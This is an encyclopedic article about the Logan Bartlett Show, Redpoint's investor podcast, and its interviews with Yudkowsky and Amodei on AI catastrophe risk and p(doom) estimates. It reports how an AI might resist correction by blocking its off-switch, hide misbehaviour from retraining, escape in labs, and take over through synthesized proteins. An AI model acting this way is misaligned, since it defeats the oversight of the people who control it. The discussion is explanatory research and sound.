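# The Logan Bartlett Show and its interviews on AI risk

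## The show, its host and other podcasts run by investors

*The Logan Bartlett Show* is a podcast of long interviews, mostly with founders and chief executives of technology companies. Its host, Logan Bartlett, invests in software companies for Redpoint Ventures, the Silicon Valley venture capital firm that publishes the show. Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies, so many of the guests run the kind of company Bartlett invests in. In 2023 he also discussed the dangers of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer who argues that AI will end humanity, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a company that builds AI despite the risk of catastrophe.

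Some terms from that argument need defining. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An open model is an AI model whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, often with no agreed definition or time limit, so two people who give the same figure may still disagree substantially. The podcast uses such terms more loosely. In its notes to the Yudkowsky episode, *The Logan Bartlett Show* refers to systems "aligned with human values and interests", which is a more demanding standard than pursuing the makers' goals, since the makers might want something bad.

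### From *Cartoon Avatars* to *The Logan Bartlett Show*

Bartlett joined Redpoint in 2020 after six years at Battery Ventures, another venture firm. According to his Redpoint biography, *Logan Bartlett*, he focuses on business software and mostly invests at Series B and Series C, when a startup usually has a product and customers and wants money to grow. Before Battery, he spent four years in investment banking, according to StepStone Group's 2024 speaker biography, also titled *Logan Bartlett*.

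The podcast began in 2022 as *Cartoon Avatars*, a name that refers to the cartoon picture Bartlett used on Twitter. The original blurb introduced him by his job at Redpoint, then described him as "maybe even better known for his and his cartoon avatar's posting". It offered listeners what people in technology discuss in private group chats, "from the memes and Twitter beefs to the idiot billionaires". The tone suggests that Redpoint was willing to try things a bank probably wouldn't.

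Early episodes mixed banter, news and interviews. Bartlett (2022), in *Braze's Bill Magnuson talks the "aha moment" and advice for entrepreneurs*, spent ten minutes talking with Rashad Assir about the TikTok videos Assir made for Redpoint, then interviewed a friend who ran a marketing software company. Assir later became the podcast's executive producer. That autumn the show followed Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX almost week by week. Zach Weinberg, a health-technology founder and harsh critic of crypto, returned repeatedly to debate its defenders, and the compilation that closed the first year contains at least three of those debates. The show had other regular voices before him, and a listener who reviewed *The Logan Bartlett Show* on Apple's podcast service in August 2022 much preferred Weinberg to "the 2 old hosts".

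These debates built the show's reputation. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira told the journalist David Lidsky that it was the debate forum the technology industry had lacked, and Shapira (2023) repeated the remark on Twitter when Lidsky's profile of Bartlett came out. Part of the profile survives as Trusted Insight's *Logan Bartlett's reluctant journey to tech podcast stardom* (2023). Lidsky presented the show's change of name as the moment when Bartlett accepted that he had become a podcaster, "at least for one more year".

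The podcast changed its name from Cartoon Avatars to The Logan Bartlett Show between late December 2022 and late January 2023. On 23 December the hosts were still "wrapping up our first year of Cartoon Avatars", and on 21 January episode 48 opened with a chapter called "Introducing the Logan Bartlett Show". Some podcast directories kept the old name for at least another year.

### The later format and the catalogue

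Under its new name, the show usually had one main guest per episode, occasionally two, and focused on practical advice. Redpoint promises "tactics, lessons, and frameworks" on hiring, sales, product and fundraising, and aims the show at chief executives, investors and board members. The newsletter of *The Logan Bartlett Show* has a similar description: "For people building companies - from the people who've done it." Bartlett also went beyond business advice, with episodes in the spring of 2025 on tariffs, supersonic flight, the pay of college athletes and the revival of extinct species.

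Redpoint's *The Logan Bartlett Show* (2022) had 163 episodes by May 2026, roughly 240 hours of audio. The numbering stops at 150 because specials and compilations often have no number. The median episode lasts 88 minutes, and most last between 71 and 102 minutes. The Yudkowsky episode lasts three hours and 18 minutes, more than twice the median.

The show seems to have stopped after slowing down in mid-2025. Bartlett released twelve episodes in the ten weeks from 10 April to 20 June 2025, then only two in the following twelve weeks. The second of these, with Bret Taylor, who runs the AI company Sierra and chairs the board of OpenAI, came out on 12 September 2025. Eight months later nothing had followed it, and in June 2026 a directory entry for the show still ended with the same run of episodes. In December 2026 Redpoint's own page for the show still had an invitation to listen "every Friday"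 above an empty list of recent episodes. The empty list is weak evidence that the show has ended, because the page's scripts may have failed to load, but fifteen months without a sign of a new episode is better evidence.

### How much of it concerns AI risk

Very little of the show is about AI risk. Between October 2022 and early May 2023 Bartlett released 28 numbered episodes, and five of them were chiefly about AI. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, talked about image generators and the open model Stable Diffusion. Two colleagues from Redpoint explained the technology to beginners, and two of the firm's senior partners discussed venture capital and why AI would be bigger than mobile phones. The other two episodes, one with the economist Robin Hanson and one with Yudkowsky, were about whether AI might kill everyone. Later interviews with Amodei and with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder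 of DeepMind, bring the total on AI risk to four out of 163 episodes, or about one in forty. The total would be higher if it included every founder who spent a few minutes on regulation.

Redpoint divides each recording into titled chapters with starting times, which give some idea of how long an episode stays on a subject. The table covers five later episodes whose guests worked in AI or discussed it at some length, and counts the chapters whose titles mention safety, regulation or distrust of AI.

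| Episode | Guest | Chapters | On safety, regulation or distrust | Time on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | Mike Volpi, investor at Index Ventures | 29 | 1 | about 4 minutes |
| 97 | Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of Perplexity | 25 | 1 | 49 seconds |
| 148 | Joe Hudson, coach to research teams at OpenAI | 17 | 1 | about 5 minutes |
| 149 | Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce | 15 | 0 | none |
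| 150 | Bret Taylor, chief executive of Sierra | 14 | 0 | none |

The Srinivas figure is the most striking. He is a founder who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, and his interview runs for more than an hour and a half, but the chapter called "AI Safety and Regulation: A Founder's Perspective" lasts less than a minute. Taylor's case is odder still, since he chairs the board of OpenAI and his chapters deal with pricing, competition, software agents and careers. The chapter lists show what Redpoint thought its listeners would come for, but they are only a rough measure of how much guests talked about danger. A guest can bring it up under any heading, and Hudson's list has another chapter, "Reflections on AI and World War II", that might well belong in the count.

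The AI interviews were rare, but the producers counted them among the best things they made in 2023. The show's compilation of that year's best moments has fifteen clips. Amodei's is by far the longest at about 15 minutes, and Yudkowsky's runs for nearly six. Together they fill 21 of the 93 minutes.

### Why a venture firm runs a podcast

An investor-hosted podcast is presented by a venture capitalist and usually produced or paid for by the investor's firm. These podcasts exist because venture capital firms compete for founders. A firm raises money from outside investors, buys minority stakes in startups and hopes that a few of them grow enormously. The most promising founders can often choose among several firms offering much the same money, so a firm they already know and like has an advantage. It may also hear about a company before its rivals do. Venture capitalists call the supply of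 possible investments "deal flow".

Bartlett discussed the connection in July 2022 with Abe Finkelstein, whose firm invests in venture funds, including Redpoint's. Finkelstein's first question in *VC Interview* (2022) was whether content marketing is a critical tool for deal flow. His summary describes Twitter and *Cartoon Avatars* as ways for Bartlett to share inside knowledge and make the brand more visible. The subject also came up on the podcast, in a December 2022 episode with the investor Semil Shah that has chapters on venture capitalists' early attempts at publishing and on where his deals come from.

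Guests benefit too, because they get an hour or more to explain themselves to people who may want to work for them, buy from them or fund them. Salesforce reposted The Logan Bartlett Show's *Marc Benioff (CEO, Salesforce)* in its own newsroom, which suggests the company was pleased with the interview.

Other investors also run podcasts. Jason Calacanis, an investor who was a guest in October 2022, co-hosts *All-In*, where a group of investors discuss the week's news, and the large venture firm Andreessen Horowitz publishes the *a16z Podcast*. Redpoint has at least two other programmes, *Vital Signs* on health technology and *Unsupervised Learning* on AI. It advertises *Unsupervised Learning* in the notes to Bartlett's episodes and describes it as analysis of the AI landscape "and what it means for businesses and the world". Having a separate AI programme gives Redpoint less reason to book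 AI researchers on Bartlett's more general show, which may partly explain why his later AI guests were mostly people selling products. The firm also makes short comic videos about venture capital, with titles like "Red Flags in a VC".

The same guests often appear on several of these shows. Amodei, for example, gave interviews to the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in August 2023, a16z in September and Bartlett in October.

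### The conflicts of interest

The plainest conflict of interest arises when the host owns part of the guest's company, which happened several times. Bartlett led Redpoint's investment in the security company Cyera, and in May 2025 he interviewed its chief executive about fundraising, among other things. He also led the investment in Ramp, which makes software for managing company spending and was worth $8 billion at the time of Lidsky's profile. Ramp's chief executive appears in the compilation for 2022. At Battery, Bartlett had helped lead investments in Amplitude and Braze, and the heads of both came on the show. The former sales chief of Snowflake, which Redpoint names among its holdings whenever it introduces itself, was a guest in June 2025.

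None of this was secret. The notes to the Amplitude episode, for example, mention "Logan's early investment" in the company. Disclosure lets listeners be careful, but a host with money in the company may still leave out awkward questions. One early reviewer on Apple's podcast service dismissed the show as a poor imitation of *All-In*, meant mostly to promote the hosts' own investments. Another, in October 2023, praised Bartlett for "pushing back on guests". Two anonymous reviews are too little evidence to judge the show by, and both could be right about different episodes.

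The stakes relevant to the interviews on AI risk would be those in AI developers. StepStone Group's list of Bartlett's investments does not include Anthropic, OpenAI or Stability AI, and neither do the holdings that Redpoint names in its episode notes. Both lists are partial. Redpoint manages $6 billion and has stakes in far more companies than the four it names, so its funds could still include a stake in one of these developers.

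The broader interest would exist even without any such stake. Redpoint invests in software companies, more and more of which build their products on models from the large AI developers. Those companies stand to gain if AI spreads quickly, and many could lose if governments slow or halt it. A host in that position has a reason, whether or not he notices it, to find the optimists persuasive.

Redpoint's interest is a poor guide to whom Bartlett was willing to invite in spring 2023. On 7 April he released the conversation with Hanson, under the title "So AI Is Not Going to Kill Us All?" A week later he released one with his two senior partners on why AI would be bigger than mobile. On 6 May he gave more than three hours to Yudkowsky, whose argument, if correct, would make the partners' forecast unimportant. It is hard to see how that episode helped Redpoint's portfolio. The firm's interest may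 be a better guide to what Bartlett asked his guests, but checking that would require the recordings.

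## Eliezer Yudkowsky's case that AI will end humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that worked on alignment long before most AI researchers took the subject seriously. Bartlett released their conversation as episode 63 on 6 May 2023, and Metacast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Explains How AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2023) gives its length as three hours and 18 minutes. In *Time* magazine that March, Yudkowsky had called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and he was appearing on a series of podcasts to explain why.

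In his notes to The Logan Bartlett Show's episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Explains How AI Could Destroy Humanity*, Bartlett wrote that he hoped to "bridge the divide" between people who think "we're headed off a cliff" and people who think AI is "not a big deal". He also assured listeners that Yudkowsky "genuinely believes all of the stuff he says", presumably because he expected some of them to doubt it.

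The podcast directory upcarta still lists the episode under a grimmer title, *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Says It's Too Late to Save Humanity* (2023). The web address of the show's own page also contains the "too late" wording, so the milder title probably came second. The milder title is also more accurate, since the two men spent 14 minutes on "The most optimistic path to us surviving".

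People who already followed the subject liked the interview. Shapira called it his "#1 content recommendation of the last few years". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #11* (2023), an issue of his weekly newsletter, advised newcomers to start with it and then go on to Yudkowsky's more advanced interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He thought it worked because Bartlett asked his questions and then let Yudkowsky talk.

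The show's list of 22 chapters gives the subjects but not Yudkowsky's answers, though he was making the same case in many places that spring. The same issue of the newsletter reprints Yudkowsky's long Twitter reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, in which he tried to condense the argument into five points.

### What training does to a system's goals

Developers train a model with a loss function, a formula that measures how far its outputs are from the ones they want. For a language model the usual formula is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is zero if the model gave that word a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, without anyone writing goals into the system.

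Bartlett and Yudkowsky spent about five minutes on loss functions, which much of the argument depends on. In his reply to Chalmers, Yudkowsky claims that training with a loss function selects for behaviour but does not determine what drives it. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave people a taste for sugar, a sex drive and a fondness for children rather than a desire for as many descendants as possible. Those drives led to descendants under the conditions of the time, but contraception later let people satisfy the sex drive without having children. Yudkowsky expects gradient descent to produce "some similar weird thing", with drives that match the developers' wishes during training but diverge from them later.

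He also thinks that very few of the goals an AI could have are the right ones. If describing what people value takes even 100 bits of information beyond what training supplies, a random guess has one chance in 2<sup>100</sup> of being right, or about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Gradient descent does far better than a random guess, so this figure matters only if he is right that training is bad at producing the intended goals.

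Slightly wrong goals would be tolerable if people could correct them later. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets its makers do so. MIRI worked on about the simplest case anyone could devise, a system with two possible sets of goals and a button that swaps one for the other, but "we did not succeed," Yudkowsky wrote. The system has a reason to stop people pressing the button if it expects a higher score with the button unpressed, and a reason to trick someone into pressing it if it expects a higher score after the swap. Designers can balance the scores so that the system is indifferent, but then it has no reason to keep the button working.

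### Alarms, takeoff and proteins

An early chapter is titled "What is the purpose of a firm alarm?", surely a mistake for "fire alarm". type3.audio's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists the AI fire alarm among the ideas he is best known for. He explained it in a 2017 essay, using an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Among people sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 38% of groups of three. People in groups looked at one another, saw calm faces and stayed. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable, and that no event will do the same for AI. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter still proposed treating a robot that can repair old houses as the alarm, because an AI with such robots could probably keep itself going without people.

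How much warning people get depends on how quickly AI capability rises. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or less, typically because AI is doing the research that improves AI. The economist Robin Hanson has argued with Yudkowsky about this since 2008. Hanson thinks progress comes in many small pieces from many places, so no single system is likely to get far ahead of the rest. Bartlett interviewed him a month before Yudkowsky, in The Logan Bartlett Show's *So AI Is Not Going to Kill Us All?* (2023), which also has a chapter on fast takeoff and links to the old debate in its notes. Shapira, who estimated the chance of AI doom at 45% and put Hanson's estimate at under 1%, recommended that interview as well.

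The speed of takeoff is probably the most disputed part of the case. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, wrote out the argument as a series of premises. The third was that developers will soon scale the first AIs able to do real science until they could kill everyone. Mowshowitz, who broadly agrees with the conclusion, reported that he and most others doubt this premise more than any other. He expects disaster even if it is false, because he sees so many other obstacles.

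When people ask how a program could hurt anyone, Yudkowsky usually answers with protein folding. Proteins are the molecular machines of living cells, and their shape determines what they do. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict those shapes from the underlying sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for half a century. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky imagined a much more capable system that designs new proteins, emails the DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory and persuades somebody to mix the proteins the laboratory mails back. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines that build deadlier ones. In the Bartlett interview, the chapter on protein folding leads into "The deadly stuff", the longest chapter at nearly 22 minutes.

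The scenario is easy to criticize, because real biology takes years of failed experiments and thinking faster may not shorten them much. But Yudkowsky offers it only as an example. In his April 2023 TED talk (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*), he compared the situation to chess, where a beginner can't say which moves a far stronger player will use to win but can be confident of losing. The comparison is only partly fair, because a chess player starts with an equal army and an AI starts out dependent on people for its electricity and chips.

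### Building first and fixing later

"Can't we let tech develop AI and then fix the problems?" is a natural question from a software investor, because software companies routinely release flawed products and repair them later. This approach had serious defenders, including Microsoft's chief economist. Mowshowitz quoted the economist, who opposed regulating AI before it had done some meaningful harm and pointed out that driving licences were introduced only after dozens of people had died in car accidents.

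Yudkowsky accepts that people normally solve hard problems by trial and error. He told Chalmers he was not claiming that alignment would be impossible with decades to work on it and unlimited chances to see what went wrong and try again. But he argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not allow a second attempt. People could introduce driving tests in response to car crashes because the crashes left others alive to do so. In the TED talk he added that an AI smart enough to be truly dangerous will differ in important ways from the weaker ones its developers practised on, so their fixes may fail the first time it matters.

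Yudkowsky also thinks that fixing problems as they appear can make things worse, because developers who keep retraining a system until it stops misbehaving may end up with one that misbehaves only where they can't see it. He said, "When you optimize against visible failure, you optimize against visibility." He compared this to a country that tries to make dictatorship work by rejecting every visibly evil candidate, and gets an invisibly evil dictator long before it gets a good one.

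The most promising version of Bartlett's suggestion is to have limited AI systems help with alignment before anyone builds a dangerous one. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reprinted, Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for limits on AI, objected that real autonomous research requires the ability to plan. Seb Krier of DeepMind answered that the systems need not be fully autonomous, since AlphaFold brought huge progress without acting on its own. Neither point settles whether the approach would work, because that also depends on how suddenly capability rises. If it rises gradually, developers will meet many of the same failures in systems too weak to do lasting damage, which makes Yudkowsky's claim that there is only one critical attempt much weaker. If it jumps, he is right that what developers learn from weaker systems may not carry over.

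### Why a superintelligence would end humanity

Near the end, Bartlett asked why "anything super intelligent" would try to end humanity. Yudkowsky once had a similar intuition. He founded MIRI in 2000, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build superintelligence as soon as possible, assuming that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be good. The interview covers this history in a 12-minute chapter called "Maybe AI doesn't end up automatically doing the right thing".

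Yudkowsky's explanation since then has not depended on the AI hating anyone. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, summarized the argument in The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025). He argued that most objectives are easier to achieve in a transformed world, and that most transformations would kill people because they can survive only within a narrow range of conditions. When Soares remarked that AIs never need to eat, the host, Nate Hagens, objected that they need electricity. His objection does little to weaken the argument, because needing vast amounts of energy gives an AI another reason to rebuild the planet to suit itself.

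That spring, the economist Alex Tabarrok raised the friendlier possibility that people would end up like dogs, which do rather well living with a cleverer species, though he added that he didn't want to be a dog. Yudkowsky replied that dogs did not design humans to be kind to dogs. People keep dogs because they can't yet make anything that does the same job better, and even so they breed and neuter them for convenience. He granted that a superintelligence might have some use for small, stupid creatures, but said it could build ones that suited its purposes better than people do and used less energy.

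That is a good reply to anyone who hopes to be useful to a superintelligence. It is weaker against the idea that an AI might care about people a little, for their own sake, and leave them a planet because doing so would take almost none of its resources. Yudkowsky can rule that out only if training almost completely fails to give the AI human values.

### Understanding human values and having them

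Training may bring an AI closer to the intended goals than Yudkowsky argues, and people who think so usually cite GPT-4, which OpenAI released two months before the interview. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett noted that MIRI's older writings had treated specifying human values in a form a machine could use as very hard. For example, a genie told to get your mother out of a burning building might blow up the building. GPT-4 can plainly identify that outcome as unintended, and it judges most everyday outcomes about as sensibly as a person would. Barnett concluded that a large part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI expected.

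Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it act on them. Yudkowsky had made much the same point to Chalmers in May, writing that the target would stay hard to hit even if the system started out "knowing a lot about humans". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also uneasy about the standard method of getting models to behave, in which people rate their answers. He called it the wrong approach for the long term, according to Mowshowitz's summary of an interview from that week.

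The reply is correct, but it leaves Yudkowsky's case heavily dependent on the comparison with evolution. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that the comparison fails because evolution shaped only genes, which set up a brain that then learned its values from experience, whereas gradient descent adjusts the parameters that produce the model's behaviour. Developers therefore have much finer control than evolution had. Pope's objection seems strong enough to rule out near certainty of extinction. It doesn't show that developers will use their control well, and a risk far below Yudkowsky's estimate could still be alarming. On the same show, five months after Yudkowsky's interview, Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

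### The way out, and the investors

In his reply to Chalmers that spring, Yudkowsky described one route to survival, though he called it "a wack plan". It would begin with an effective international moratorium on advanced AI. Researchers would then use a weaker and narrower system, something like a future AlphaFold, to find ways of making people considerably more intelligent, and those people might be able to solve alignment. He has stuck with the idea, and his later interview on The Trajectory was titled *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*.

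In the last four minutes, Bartlett raised an awkward question, "What role do VCs play in this?" He deserves credit for asking, given how much the companies backed by his firm, Redpoint, stand to gain from AI. The show's notes include the question but not Yudkowsky's answer. Elsewhere that year, Yudkowsky complained that investors were piling money into AI blindly and that some of it would probably accomplish something, which he considered dangerous.

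### The book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They mean the title literally, provided the builders use anything like current methods, and they ask for an international ban. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that making a modern AI is "a bit like growing an organism", and that people would die "as a side effect" once such systems became clever enough to rearrange the world. Some who share the worry prefer more cautious wording. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser compared the book's message with Mowshowitz's version, in which everyone "probably" dies if somebody builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions.

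El Louadi (2025) objected in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the evidence from 2023 to 2025 contained no sustained self-improvement by AI, no autonomous strategic awareness and no misalignment that resisted correction. He also argued that a financial bubble had exaggerated the fear, but overpriced shares are not evidence of what a superintelligence would do. His objection about the missing evidence deserves more attention, though Yudkowsky's argument is about systems more capable than any that existed in 2025.

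Soares thinks the warning signs have already appeared. He told Clearer Thinking that AIs now do things nobody asked for or wanted, and that in the lab some try to escape, though they aren't close to succeeding. He left open whether these attempts are worrying in themselves. He fears what the same strange drives would do in a much more capable system.

This supports Bartlett's suggestion more than Soares might like, because researchers can study a failed escape they can see and try to fix the problem. The suggestion is less reassuring about the failures Yudkowsky fears most, those that retraining has taught a system to hide.

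## Dario Amodei's case for building AI despite the risk of catastrophe

Dario Amodei builds advanced AI, though he shares much of Yudkowsky's worry about it. He led the work at OpenAI on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT, and in 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. Bartlett released his interview with Amodei on 6 October 2023 as *EP 82* of The Logan Bartlett Show. It lasts an hour and 49 minutes, including about 29 minutes of chapters on safety, misuse, pausing or catastrophe.

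News reports quoted only a few sentences from the interview, nearly all about the odds of disaster and what AI might achieve if things go well. Amodei's other interviews and essays are better sources for the reasoning behind the rest of his position.

### Leaving OpenAI, and why scale matters

Ten days before the episode, Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that Amodei left OpenAI because he wanted to build a model people could trust more. He and his colleagues believed that models would keep improving with more data and computing power, but that this scaling alone wouldn't make them safe. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations (2025) that he had doubted OpenAI was serious enough about the second point.

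Bartlett spent six minutes on Amodei's claim, made on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that August, that scaling and safety are intertwined. Some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable models, and some safety methods work only with them. For example, Anthropic trains its models partly by having a model criticize and rewrite its own answers according to written principles, which a weak model does badly. A company that wants to do this research therefore needs models near the frontier, and investors and customers to pay for them.

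Some safety research doesn't need such models. The same week, Anthropic published a widely praised study of the concepts inside a tiny, single-layer language model. Mowshowitz wondered in his newsletter why researchers didn't do more of their work on simple models. He also warned that the result might not carry over to large models, and that concern is Amodei's reason for building large ones.

### How his forecasts have done

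The episode's title mentions predictions through 2030, and Bartlett and Amodei spent 12 minutes on 2024 alone. Amodei has also made forecasts with dates attached elsewhere, and three of them give a fair idea of his record.

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate committee that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The timing of his prediction looks good, although his own company judged the danger.

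Amodei's forecast about programming was too early. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In mid-2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. That is an enormous change in a few years, but well short of essentially all code everywhere.

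The third forecast is still open, since its period runs until 2029. In his 2024 introduction to *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, the journalist Ezra Klein said Amodei expected the kinds of systems people knew from science fiction in two to five years.

Amodei avoids the usual term for such systems, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He and Bartlett discussed his dislike of the term for nearly five minutes. On the Big Technology Podcast (2025), he dismissed both "AGI" and "superintelligence" as marketing terms. His dislike fits his belief that AI capability rises along a smooth curve, since there may then be no particular day when AGI arrives.

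### What the 10 to 25 per cent covers

Near the end of the interview, Amodei put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. Blaze Media's *Google invests $2 billion in AI company* quotes him more fully as saying that it "might be somewhere between" the two numbers, so this was a rough personal guess. Three months earlier, he had told Fortune (2023) that the risk of AI going wrong was "maybe 10% or 20%".

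According to IBTimes UK, Amodei's estimate includes "something going wrong with the model itself", misuse by people, organisations or countries, and AI causing conflict among them. A war between nuclear powers over AI could therefore count even if every model worked exactly as its makers intended, and so could an engineered plague that killed a tenth of humanity.

Amodei's estimate is for catastrophe, so the chance of extinction must be lower unless every such catastrophe kills everyone. People differ on how much lower. *List of p(doom) values*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI, cites a study in which experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12% and the existential risk at 3%. Applying the same ratio to Amodei's range would give an existential risk of about 2.5% to 6%, but he gave no such ratio on the show, so this figure is only illustrative.

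He also said there was a 75 to 90 per cent chance that "everything goes fine". That range is 100 per cent minus his estimate of the chance of catastrophe, so it leaves no room for outcomes in between, such as permanent mass unemployment, which few people would call fine but which might not wreck civilisation.

Amodei wants to build AI in large part because of the good it could do. He told Bartlett that it might be possible to cure cancer, extend human lifespan and solve mental illness. His motive is partly personal. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate, according to Fortune (2025), rose from 50% to about 95% within the next three or four years, and Amodei concluded from this that delay also causes deaths.

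### How the number spread

Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* quoted the estimate accurately on 17 October, eleven days after the episode, but didn't mention Bartlett's show. Reports the following week named the show but misstated the estimate. NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) gave the right date but turned the estimate into a one-in-four chance of "wiping out humanity". Blaze Media, relying on the Daily Mail, ran a headline about destroying humanity and dated the remark to "earlier this week", when it was about three weeks old.

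Coverage soon stopped naming the show. CryptoRank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe* referred only to "a recent interview". By February 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* was reporting a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI "could destroy humanity", without mentioning where Amodei had said it. Many readers must have seen the figure only in this form, without its source or original meaning.

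Amodei gave another estimate in September 2025, when the host of an Axios event asked for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," he replied, then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, which isn't what he had estimated in 2023. His new answer is at the top of his old range, but its wording is much vaguer, so it isn't good evidence that he had become more pessimistic.

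Amodei's estimate returned to the news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed Amodei's 25% alongside other people's extinction estimates, while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gave the original range for "a catastrophic outcome" without giving its source. Hubinger's estimate is much more alarming than Amodei's, even though the number is smaller, because it covers only extinction, the worst possible outcome, and only the next ten years.

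### The trouble with p(doom)

These mix-ups happen easily because people use p(doom) for different events. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. PauseAI warns about this in its list. Some estimates are conditional on somebody building a superintelligence, while others include the chance that nobody does.

A person's estimate can change a great deal depending on the event in question, so a headline could accurately attribute very different numbers to the same person. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% for extinction.

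Even with a precise definition, the probability would be hard to estimate because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has himself offered 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Such estimates still indicate how worried someone is. It matters that the head of a leading AI company didn't answer 0.1%, but the difference between 10% and 25% matters much less.

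### Villain, or merely mistaken?

People who already feared AI reacted angrily that week, and Mowshowitz collected some of their posts in his newsletter. The writer Cate Hall called it "completely insane" for a company to say there was a 25% chance its product would "kill every person on earth". Another writer, Sasha Chapin, thought that anyone building the technology who honestly believed those odds was a supervillain, and that Anthropic should be shut down.

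Both misread the number as the odds of killing everyone. Hall also treated it as the risk from Anthropic's product, whereas Amodei was talking about the technology as a whole. Correcting these mistakes doesn't answer their complaint, because nobody would let a company sell an aircraft with a 10% chance of a catastrophe that killed millions, even if some people would survive.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI offered a better-aimed criticism, arguing that it makes no sense to shut down the company that admits the danger and ignore the ones that keep quiet, since the technology is equally risky either way. Punishing candour would also lead other executives to say less. Bensinger could imagine situations in which an altruist should build something that might destroy the world, because the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm. He thought Amodei sincerely believed he was in such a situation, but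 was "mistaken, not a supervillain".

Mowshowitz was a little more sympathetic. He thought building AI as safely as possible might be defensible if the company reduced the overall risk and loudly told the public the truth. But in the same issue he quoted Akash Wasil's complaint that Anthropic and other influential organisations had stopped visibly pushing for stronger action. The campaign group Control AI objected that the companies admitting their products might kill people were also "calling the shots" on regulation.

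### Whether a careful developer lowers the risk

The defence of Anthropic starts from the belief that somebody will build powerful AI soon, whatever Anthropic does. If so, it may be better for a careful company to be among the leaders, where it can study the most capable models and influence its rivals. For this argument to work, Anthropic has to be safer than the company that would otherwise take its place, and by enough to make up for speeding everyone else up. Amodei doesn't have to be the only person who can be trusted with AI, and he called the suggestion that he sees himself that way an "outrageous lie" on the Big Technology Podcast, as Fortune reported.

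To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a careful company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it reaches the most powerful systems first, and a careless one has a 25% chance. Let *q* be the probability that the careful company gets there first, and *d* the percentage points of risk it adds by speeding up the race. Without the careful company, the risk is 25%. With it, the risk in percent is 10*q* + 25(1 − *q*) + *d*, which is lower only if *d* is less than 15*q*. A careful company with a 20% chance of coming first would therefore raise the overall risk if it added more than three points.

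This leaves out Anthropic's influence on rivals, which may be the best argument for the company. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that other developers had copied its safety policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish comparable ones within about eight months. Rivals can copy the policy more easily than the caution behind it, but having written rules probably makes them a bit safer.

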